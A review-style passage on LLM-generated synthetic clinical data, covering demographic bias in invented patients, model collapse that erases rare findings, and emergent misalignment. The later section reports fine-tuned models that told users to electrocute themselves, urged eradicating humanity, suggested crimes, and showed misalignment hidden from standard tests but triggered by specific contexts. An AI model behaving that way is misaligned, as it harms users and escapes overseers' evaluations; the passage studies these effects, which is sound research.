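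Later models still react to such details, though sometimes only slightly. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays, varying the patient's stated race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations, but the largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between two neighbouring categories. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, basic prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced ten significant demographic differences in accuracy, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Reasoning may help a model more when it is given a patient than when it has to invent one. Both studies tested judgement rather than record writing, so they are relevant to the labels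 a model might assign in a synthetic dataset but do not show what patients it would invent.

### What a student would learn from the skew

A small invented example shows how a skewed dataset could change a diagnosis. Suppose a disease affects men and women equally, so that real cases and real controls (patients without the disease) are each half women. A generator writes the cases and makes 90% of them women, while the controls stay half women. A student that fits these data will treat sex as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on the likelihood ratio, the share of a sex among cases divided by its share among controls:

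- for men, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2
- for women, 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

In reality, both ratios are 1 and sex says nothing about the disease.

One updates a probability by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio. Suppose a patient's symptoms should give a 50% probability of disease, which is odds of 1. For a man, the student's estimate is odds of 0.2, or a probability of 0.2/1.2, about 17%. For a woman with the same symptoms, it is odds of 1.8, or a probability of 1.8/2.8, about 64%. If the tool raises an alert at 30%, it will flag the woman but not the man.

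The numbers for heart failure are nearly the same, with the sexes reversed. GPT-4 made 90% of Krieger's heart failure patients men, although men make up only about half of real patients. With balanced controls, a student model trained on those cases would estimate the woman's probability of heart failure at 17%.

The example assumes that sex and symptoms are independent pieces of evidence and that the student uses both fully. A difference in the proportion of women between cases and controls skews the diagnosis, so a developer needs to count men and women in both groups. If the same generator also wrote the controls and made 90% of them women, both ratios would return to 1, but the student would have too few men to learn from. Adding real data reduces the skew without removing it. With equal numbers of real and generated cases, 70% of all cases would be women, and the probabilities would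 be about 38% for men and 58% for women.

### Whether students inherit the bias

There is strong evidence that generators write about stereotyped patients, because several teams have counted tens of thousands of records and found large errors. There is much less evidence on whether models trained on such records reproduce these errors. Zack, Huang, Krieger, Docking and their colleagues all examined what models wrote or diagnosed, but none trained another model on the results.

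Some of the most relevant experiments come from outside medicine. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) fine-tunes models on mixtures of real and synthetic text and tests them on tasks related to social bias. It warns that fine-tuning can pass on and even amplify a generator's biases, a risk it treats separately from a general loss of accuracy. The distinction is useful in medicine, where a model trained on generated records could keep a good overall score while doing worse for one group of patients.

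Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found that smaller models distilled from larger ones (students) can be more biased than the larger models (teachers). A model is biased in this sense if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't cause it. They trained language and image models of several sizes and compared each model's score on ordinary test data with its score on examples where the shortcut fails. The gap was generally wider for students than for their teachers. A bigger teacher did not reliably help, and sometimes widened the gap for the smallest students. Students close to their teachers in size did better, and some students got examples right that their teachers got wrong.

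In the heart failure example, sex would be such a shortcut. Cheng and colleagues showed that a student model can rely on a shortcut more than its teacher does, but their result doesn't establish how often this happens with medical notes. Their students learned to match the teachers' output probabilities on existing datasets, whereas a clinical student usually learns from text that the teacher wrote.

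The most direct clinical evidence is reassuring, but it covers only rewritten notes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* tested whether training on rewrites made predictions of death in hospital and readmission less fair. It compared patients by age (over or under 50), sex, and ethnicity (white or non-white), measuring the gaps between groups in error rates and in the share of patients predicted to die or be readmitted. Training on rewrites did not significantly change either gap.

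This result would be expected if the bias comes mainly from inventing patients. The patients and outcomes in this study were real, so the generator had little chance to change who was ill. The result suggests that rewording alone adds little bias to these predictions, but it is not evidence about notes written from a bare prompt. The test notes were again rewrites, and the published results are averages over the three splits, which could hide a change in one of them.

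### Rebalancing the patients

Generating records could help remedy bias, since a developer can produce as many records of women with heart failure as they want. The gains from FairPlay's extra records give this idea some support.

Results from medical images are more mixed. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), a classifier first trained on controllable synthetic X-rays did better than the baseline in seven of eight groups defined by sex and race on the MIMIC dataset, but the fairness gap between groups stayed at 0.149.

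How a developer asks for balance makes a large difference. Zack and colleagues tried adding general instructions to GPT-4's prompt. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group had little effect, while telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. With a single prompt of this kind, the model has to work out the right proportions without a record of how many women it has already written about.

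A better method is to choose each patient's sex, age and race outside the model and state them in the prompt, as NHS England's pipeline does with age and sex. If the generator follows the prompt, the developer controls the proportions exactly. In the invented example, making half of the generated patients women would bring both likelihood ratios back to 1. For a disease such as lupus, where about nine in ten patients are women, the developer would have to choose between the true proportion, which keeps sex as a valid diagnostic clue, and a more even one, which gives the student model more male cases to learn from.

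Setting the demographics corrects only part of the record, however. The probability of a patient and a set of findings, given a disease, is

P(sex, findings | disease) = P(sex | disease) × P(findings | sex, disease).

The prompt fixes the first factor on the right, but the generator still determines the second. The cocaine counts in *Almost Clinical* came from prompts that had already specified ethnicity. Swapping the sex in finished notes has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the symptoms unchanged. Poulett and colleagues include a tool that does this so that reviewers can check whether a model summarises men and women differently. If used to balance training data, it would turn Robert Hale into a 58-year-old woman with the same crushing pain in the chest and left arm. The student would be trained on more notes about women, but still none about a patient like the 44-year-old with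 nausea and a dull ache.

Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, objects to rebalancing on ethical grounds. If people from deprived areas make up 15% of a population but 0.5% of a dataset, a generator can fill the gap only with approximations based largely on other people. The new dataset looks fairer, which may discourage people from the harder work of including the missing patients. Baggio concedes that we can't assume rebalancing has increased the bias in a given case, but argues that this uncertainty is a reason for caution. The argument is strongest for groups about whom little has been written, and weaker for women with heart disease, because a hospital already has real records of these patients and could use them as sources.

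*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) measured the errors that remain when the prompt sets the patient's demographics. Four models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, answered a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as patients representing 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompt told the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. Keough compared the 28,800 responses with national survey data where it existed.

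In every group Keough could check, simulated depression scores were too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The models also exaggerated some differences between groups and erased others. The gap between low- and high-income groups was 4.8 points in the simulation, compared with 2.0 in reality. Black adults score 0.33 points above white adults in reality, but scored 0.13 below them in the simulation, which was statistically indistinguishable from no gap. The small gap between Hispanic and white adults also vanished. Subtracting a fixed amount from each group's scores would not correct the data, because the way symptoms occurred together also varied from group to group.

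Part of the excess may come from comparing the simulated patients with a survey of ordinary households, since people who see a doctor tend to score higher. Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain in a comparison with primary care patients. The experiment is also limited because the models filled in questionnaires instead of writing notes. But it isolates the factor that rebalancing doesn't change, and the errors there were large even though individual patients looked plausible. Only 2.7% of the simulated patients with high scores broke a basic diagnostic rule for depression, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

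The simulated patients' scores also clustered in the middle of the scale. None of the 14,400 simulated patients who were not transgender scored in the severe range, though about 0.6% of American adults do, which would be roughly 85 people in a group that size.

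## Loss of rare findings when models train on model-written notes

The questionnaires in Keough's test came directly from general-purpose models, and they already included too few severe cases. More of these cases can disappear when a second model trains on such output, a third trains on the second's, and so on. Researchers call this model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on model output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, among them error that grows without limit, output that becomes almost uniform, and the disappearance of rare cases. They consider the most dramatic predictions unrealistic but take the threat to rare cases seriously. That threat matters most for medicine because many dangerous conditions are rare.

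### How a finding disappears

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 notes on chest pain describes an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. A generator has learned this rate exactly and writes 1,000 notes. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the probability that a batch of M items contains no example of something with frequency p:

(1 − p)^M = 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

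There is a 37% chance that none of the notes mentions a dissection. If the next model trains only on these notes and estimates frequencies by counting, it gives dissection a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover the finding.

A finding that survives the first round can still be lost in a later one. Under a formula from *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the chance that dissection has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 69% after four. For a finding that started in ten notes instead of one, the chance after four rounds is only about 2%. The number of rounds it takes to lose an item grows roughly in proportion to its original count, so common words should last for a very long time.

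Chance alone does not favour common findings. As Riis points out, the average frequency over many runs stays at 1 in 1,000, because some batches contain two or three dissections. The generator's sampling settings do favour them. A temperature T changes each token's probability pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose that at some point in a note, the model gives the usual word a probability of 99% and the word that would begin an unusual finding 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers the unusual word's probability to 0.14%. Many pipelines also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a set total probability, such as 95%. The usual word reaches that total by itself, so the generator can never pick the unusual one.

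A consistent bias of this kind does more harm than random error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) concludes that biased estimation accelerates collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues saw the effect in small language models that were each trained only on stories written by the previous model. The models' error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

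A real language model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, and it keeps some of what it learned before fine-tuning, so the loss tends to start with detail. In Riis's simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, long distinctive phrases disappear before single words do, and the text becomes more generic. A chain of clinical models might keep writing "dissection" long after it stopped describing a tearing pain between the shoulder blades.

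Counting diagnoses would miss the loss of rare findings. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on real and generated pictures of clothing. Afterwards, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Distortions between rounds can push other items into a rare category while scattering its typical members, so the category's total does not reveal the loss.

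### Four rounds on clinical text

The most detailed clinical test is *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, in which He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on several kinds of records. They fine-tuned a base model on real records and had it write a synthetic set of the same size. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the synthetic set alone, and repeated this for four generations. Restarting from the original weights each time separates the effect of the data from any damage caused by repeatedly training the same weights.

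Most of the text experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table shows results for 790 notes from i2b2, a public research collection covering several specialties.

| Text | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17.5 |
| Synthetic, generation 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.7 |
| Synthetic, generation 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.6 |
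| Synthetic, generation 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.5 |
| Synthetic, generation 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 17.5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.5 equally likely tokens. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.7% for the token that actually comes next. At 787, that probability is 0.13%.

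In the first generation, the number of distinct words fell by only 4%, but the number of distinct medical terms fell by 29%. Medical terms made up a slightly larger share of the text, so someone skimming the notes would still have seen plenty of medical language. Part of this first drop occurred because the synthetic text was shorter and had room for fewer terms. The ratios of distinct to total words that He and colleagues report imply about 447,000 words in the real text and only 260,000 in the first synthetic set. The later sets were slightly longer than the first, so length can't explain the further fall from 464 terms to 222.

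The losses were larger in chest X-ray reports. The experiment started with 216,307 real reports, and the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sampled reports no longer mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. Random sampling can't account for this, because by Suresh and colleagues' formula, even a word that appeared 20 times in the originals would have less than a 0.1% chance of disappearing in four rounds. Most of the loss probably came from the sampling settings (a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 95%, with at most 50 candidate words) and the model's imperfect fit to its training data, both of which a developer can partly control.

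The decline occurred even when the model was given information about the patient. In another experiment, a larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and medications. Actionable advice, such as when to return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words. By the fourth generation, the instructions contained nearly twice as much stock language, such as "it was a pleasure", as actionable advice. Sentences like the comforting last line of Robert Hale's note would remain.

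### Why the model's own scores look good

A collapsed model predicts its own output very well because it writes the same few sentences again and again. In one chain of GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic reports, the final perplexity was 1.08 on the model's own text and 211.5 on real reports. The typical probability of the next token was therefore about 93% on its own text and 0.5% on real reports.

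Developers can miss this loss because of how they test. They often set aside a tenth of the dataset before training and measure performance on it afterwards. If the whole dataset is synthetic, the test portion lacks the same findings as the rest, so a model's score doesn't fall if it can't recognise one of them, such as a fracture. The score may even improve from one generation to the next as the text becomes more uniform. For this reason, Apartsin and Aperstein call training on synthetic text and testing on real text the field's most trustworthy evaluation method.

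Standard measures of variety can also mislead, because the number of distinct words can rise while clinical detail is lost. He and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen3-8B, a much larger and newer model, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. This time the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but much of the growth was irrelevant, non-clinical text, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

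### False reassurance and physician rewriting

He and colleagues also trained a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Each generation was trained on the same 9,781 real images, paired with reports written by the previous generation. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when a critical abnormality was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the end, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. The main change was that the model left out real findings more often, while it invented findings about as often as before.

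This experiment shows that a model can drift far even when it is working from real patients' data. However, the setup encouraged uniform reports, because the language part of the model was frozen and the generator used beam search, which looks for the most probable report instead of drawing words at random.

Several other figures from the experiment contradict each other. He and colleagues give the fall in a combined safety score as 55% in one place (from 0.843 to 0.381) and 70% in another. The share of reports that call the image normal ends at 95% but starts at either 60% or 40.1%. Detection of pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, falls from 82% to 30% in one passage, while in another the share of all images in which the models report it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. The second count may have included reports that say "no pneumothorax", which would explain why it rose along with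 the normal reports, but the paper does not confirm this. The false reassurance rates are the same throughout the paper, so they are safer to rely on.

Two physicians then edited discharge summaries for 25 patients until the text was fit for clinical use, without knowing which generation had produced each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the first generation, which in this test had trained on real notes, 65.4% from the second, and about 87.6% from the third and fourth. Even the first generation needed far more editing than the commercial scribe in the Davis pilot, where physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. The tasks differ, since a scribe has a recording of the visit, but a generator that needs 57% of its text rewritten does not represent well the tools now writing hospital notes.

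### Mixing, filtering and volume

He and colleagues tried three remedies on chains of GPT-2 models. In the first, each generation trained on 5,000 X-ray reports, and the team replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the synthetic ones with newly drawn real reports. The table gives perplexity at the end of each chain. The paper reports a 39-fold increase for the chain with no real reports mixed in, which suggests that the initial model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text.

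| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Perplexity on own output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 | 1.08 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 1.09 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 1.49 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 1.59 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | 1.48 |
| 75% real | 6.2 | 1.54 |

He and colleagues conclude that 50 to 75% real data may be necessary, although on this measure most of the recovery came with the first 25%. The argument for a higher share comes from the text the models wrote, because the chain with 25% real data ended with a vocabulary of 43 words, compared with 62 for the chain with no real data. A model can assign a reasonable probability to an unusual report but never write one because the sampling settings exclude it. Such a model might be acceptable for reading notes but useless for generating more of them.

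These numbers are approximate. The perplexity of 8.2 has a standard deviation of 5.2, and elsewhere the paper gives different ratios for the same three mixtures, though both sets improve as the share of real data rises. The results for generated X-ray images were less encouraging. With 25% real images, the patients' ages differed from the true distribution by about 10 years on average, the same as with no real images. With 75%, the error was still 7.6 years.

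The second remedy was a filter. Another model converted each report into a list of numbers representing its content, so the team could measure how similar two reports were. They kept the synthetic reports closest to real ones and the real reports least like the others. At 25% real data, the filter raised the final vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and kept more of the medical terms, but it hardly changed perplexity.

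This filter protects rare cases when it chooses unusual real reports, but it may remove them when it chooses synthetic reports that resemble their nearest real neighbours. This is because a report of a rare finding has few close neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which filtering against nearby examples eliminated rare types first. Riis's theory also implies that selecting text for correctness or novelty can preserve its structure, while selection that only reflects what is already common does not.

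The third remedy, more synthetic data, failed. Raising the number of reports to 25,000 left a slightly larger vocabulary, 84 words, but worsened perplexity on real text. More notes help only when a rare finding would otherwise be missed by chance. With 5,000 notes instead of 1,000, the chance of missing the dissection in the first round falls from 37% to under 1%. But if top-p sampling has excluded it, or an earlier generation has lost it, generating more notes won't bring it back. The larger sets probably made things worse because each generation was trained for ten passes over its data, so more reports meant more adjustments of the weights towards the same narrow text.

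Other work also finds that generating more data has limits. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared ways to choose a fixed number of training examples in physics and mathematics, and found that adding a new real question helped more than adding another answer to an old one. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a problem specific to medicine. Long, complicated records produced more generated items than short ones, so repetition gave more weight to patients with detailed histories and less to rare diseases and terse notes. Removing duplicates improved the model's performance on two external tests, even when the total amount of text was the same.

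Synthetic cases can, however, improve coverage of rare diseases. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) added synthetic case narratives to real ones. Among diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, the share with any training data rose from 3.5% to 32.84%, and diagnostic accuracy improved by 7.32%. Performance kept rising as the number of synthetic cases per disease went from 1 to 30. The developers sought cases of particular diseases, so the selection did not depend on which diseases the generator would produce most often. The generator still determined how each disease was presented, though, and Poulett and colleagues warn that their own pipeline may tend towards average cases.

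### Replacement or accumulation

The chains that trained on synthetic data alone are a worst case, since each generation discards every real record. He and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment accelerates the problem and that real contamination may be more gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues argue more broadly that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete their old data after each round, when in practice they do not.

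Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out what difference this makes for linear regression, a simple statistical model. Let E be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. The error of the nth model is

- n · E if each new synthetic set replaces the previous data
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E if each new set joins the previous data.

When the sets accumulate, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten models, the squared error is 10 times the first model's if each new set replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the sets accumulate. Accumulation limits the error because the nth set is only 1/n of the total data, so its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/n². *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the same limit applies more widely, if the original real data stay in every round.

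Their experiments with language models agreed, with error rising under replacement and staying level or falling under accumulation. The models were small, with 9 to 125 million parameters, and the "real" data were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, which presumably contain few rare events to lose. The team's image experiment is more worrying for medicine because, when data accumulated, generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Average error can stay limited while minor features disappear, and the diagnosis from a chest X-ray may depend on a minor feature.

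Real collections also gain new real data over time. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed a model that estimates an average and a spread from an accumulating pool, without labels showing which items are synthetic. Its estimates converge to the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, they converge as fast as possible. Above half, they converge more slowly as the synthetic share rises. This slowdown is one reason to record which notes a machine wrote.

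Other theoretical work is less optimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the harm generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero, and that larger models can suffer more. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), which also studies a steady supply of new real data, finds that the weight given to real data in training must exceed a threshold. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation protects against collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

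Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions and assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* asks whether synthetic data leave a model worse off than real data alone. Turgeman and Tirer also assume that the generator samples faithfully from what it has learned, which clinical generators don't do. If half of every new batch is synthetic and the generator never writes about aortic dissection, the finding's frequency in new data falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The frequency does not fall to zero, but adding more data from the same mixture does not restore it to 1 in 1,000.

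Hospital records mostly fit the accumulation case, because hospitals keep their old notes, new patients arrive every day, and clinicians can correct what an AI scribe drafts. At Vanderbilt, about a fifth of new outpatient and emergency notes involved AI, well below the half at which learning slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. An ordinary hospital archive is therefore unlikely to repeat He and colleagues' four-generation decline. A slower loss is still plausible if scribes regularly leave out the same kinds of detail, and the X-ray experiment shows that real patients alone do not correct that loss. A developer who trains only on the last two years of notes, to keep up with current practice, also moves closer to the replacement case.

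Deliberately generated datasets are more exposed to this loss. Of the 59 studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 40 trained models on synthetic data alone, which amounts to one round of full replacement. One round does far less damage than four, but in the i2b2 experiment more medical terms disappeared in the first round than in any later one. Pipelines such as Term2Note, which selects its notes with Asclepius, are also influenced by earlier synthetic notes.

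## Wrong medical advice that changes a model's wider behaviour

A student model trained on wrong answers, such as mistaken triage levels, will repeat some of them. Wrong answers can also cause emergent misalignment, a less expected effect in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. It may, for instance, deceive people or encourage them to hurt themselves.

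Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trace the discovery that training on a narrow subject can change a model's wider behaviour to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Domingues and colleagues' definition requires that the harm appear outside the training subject and that a general loss of ability not explain it. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore doesn't meet the definition if it only gives more bad medical advice.

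The effect matters for synthetic records because a generator's clinical errors are often plausible enough to stay in the dataset. A developer might test the student model only on its clinical task and never find out how it answers a distressed patient.

### OpenAI's experiments with incorrect advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether training on wrong everyday advice could have the same effect as training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and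 were harder to spot. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set.

They tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

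Every set of wrong advice produced significant misalignment, while the sets of correct advice produced none. The rate was similar across domains and higher than for insecure code. About 23% of the test prompts concerned health, so the model trained on bad health advice could have scored badly partly by giving more bad health advice, but this can't explain the results for models trained on wrong advice about cars or mathematics.

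Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Some of this difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which graders classed as incoherent. Even so, errors that looked professional were about as harmful as errors any reader would catch.

The team also mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong, compared with 75% for insecure code.

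### The persona explanation

To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. They compared how active each of its 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers.

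One feature that became more active, which the team named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. It helps to cause the misalignment, since artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more probable, and imitating a character who gives bad advice makes all of them more probable at once. Such a character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model's answers on other subjects get worse too.

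A simplified calculation shows how the share of wrong answers could matter. Suppose the model imitates either a careful adviser, who is wrong 5% of the time, or a careless one, who is wrong 50% of the time. Each wrong training answer multiplies the odds that it imitates the careless adviser by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. Over a large dataset, these odds grow if more than about 22% of the answers are wrong and shrink if fewer are. A mistake that both advisers make equally often does not change the odds.

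These numbers are invented, and real fine-tuning gives less tidy results. In OpenAI's mixtures, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the health answers were wrong, even though the models gave no misaligned answers in the test. Obvious errors tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtle errors activated one for understatement, which responds to stories that play down something important. Models trained on subtle errors were also less likely to recommend anything illegal, which would make the problem harder to notice.

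### Differences between models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. Training on insecure code had this effect consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models. The medical advice affected larger models more, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment. However, the misalignment test included questions about human safety, which overlap with the training subject. Only seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that people often answer with common false beliefs.

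Domingues and colleagues removed this kind of overlap. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, left out test questions on the training subject, and measured eight behaviours, including deception and flattery. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, and size made no clear difference, contrary to Schreiber and Goldstein's result. The near-zero score may not mean that Qwen3.8-27B is safer, because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

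*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, describes the effect as brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that some bad examples have a much larger effect than others. Fine-tuning on one selected 5% of a set of bad examples led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. A developer therefore can't judge the risk just by counting the bad examples.

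### Correcting bad answers or deleting them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting wrong answers from a dataset with correcting them. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat exchanges. Some runs left out a random share of the bad answers, while others kept those questions but replaced the answers with correct ones written by another model. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned when the model was asked 56 general questions, averaged over three training runs. With the dataset unchanged, it was 28.5%.

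| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting them had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining training data helps explain the difference. After Epifano deleted half of the bad answers, the rest still made up a third of the data, and every medical answer in it was wrong. When half were corrected instead, half of the medical answers were right.

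Further comparisons suggest that the benefit comes from the correct content. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them did not clearly help. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to other medical questions lowered the misalignment rate to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction. A short round of further training on correct answers also reduced misalignment in the finished model from 28.5% to 2.4%, compared with 14.9% after the same number of steps on ordinary chat.

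A hospital that relied on multiple-choice medical benchmarks would have missed the damage. Every version of the model scored within one point of the original on these benchmarks, even though the graded quality of its written medical answers varied by more than 50 points.

### Mixing bad advice with ordinary data

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the main counter-evidence. They also trained models on half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat, but found negligible misalignment in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained four more models on bad advice about finance or extreme sports. Only one, a finance model, was clearly misaligned, and 18% of its answers were misaligned. They attribute the low rates to the chat data.

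The chat data can't be the whole explanation, because Epifano's mixture had the same proportions, took its bad advice from the same collection and still produced a rate of 28.5%. The choice of model may matter more. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which models trained on medical data gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time for Qwen3-32B but only 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the smaller model may have had little misalignment for chat data to suppress. Karvonen and colleagues also used only ten test prompts, since their main aim was to evaluate a tool for interpreting activations. Their result shows that bad medical advice doesn't always misalign a model, but it is weak evidence that adding chat data prevents the problem.

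Mixing in harmless data can also hide misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. A model trained on another mixture, with 20% insecure code, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

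This is a particular concern for clinical models, because nearly all the text they receive in use resembles their training data. Testing a triage model with general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, could miss a problem that appears only when it is given a clinical note.

Estimates of how much bad data is safe also conflict. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of health answers, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. Their graphs show a noticeable effect on moral alignment only when more than about 75% of the answers were wrong, compared with 25% in OpenAI's experiment. But their conclusion warns of serious harm once 10% to 25% are wrong, so the paper is not a reliable guide to a safe level.

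### Error rates in generated notes

Published checks of generated notes count errors in different ways. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists smaller studies by Song and colleagues and by Grolleau and colleagues. The table compares these with the scribe pilot at Davis and the rewritten MIMIC notes.

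| Generated text | Invented or unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (Asgari and colleagues) | 1.47% of sentences | 3.45% |
| AI-assisted notes (Song and colleagues) | 1 in 50 notes | 6 in 50 notes |
| Summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro (Grolleau and colleagues) | 2 in 100 summaries | 25 in 100 summaries |
| Unedited scribe drafts (Taylor and colleagues) | 11.5% of drafts | 18% of drafts |
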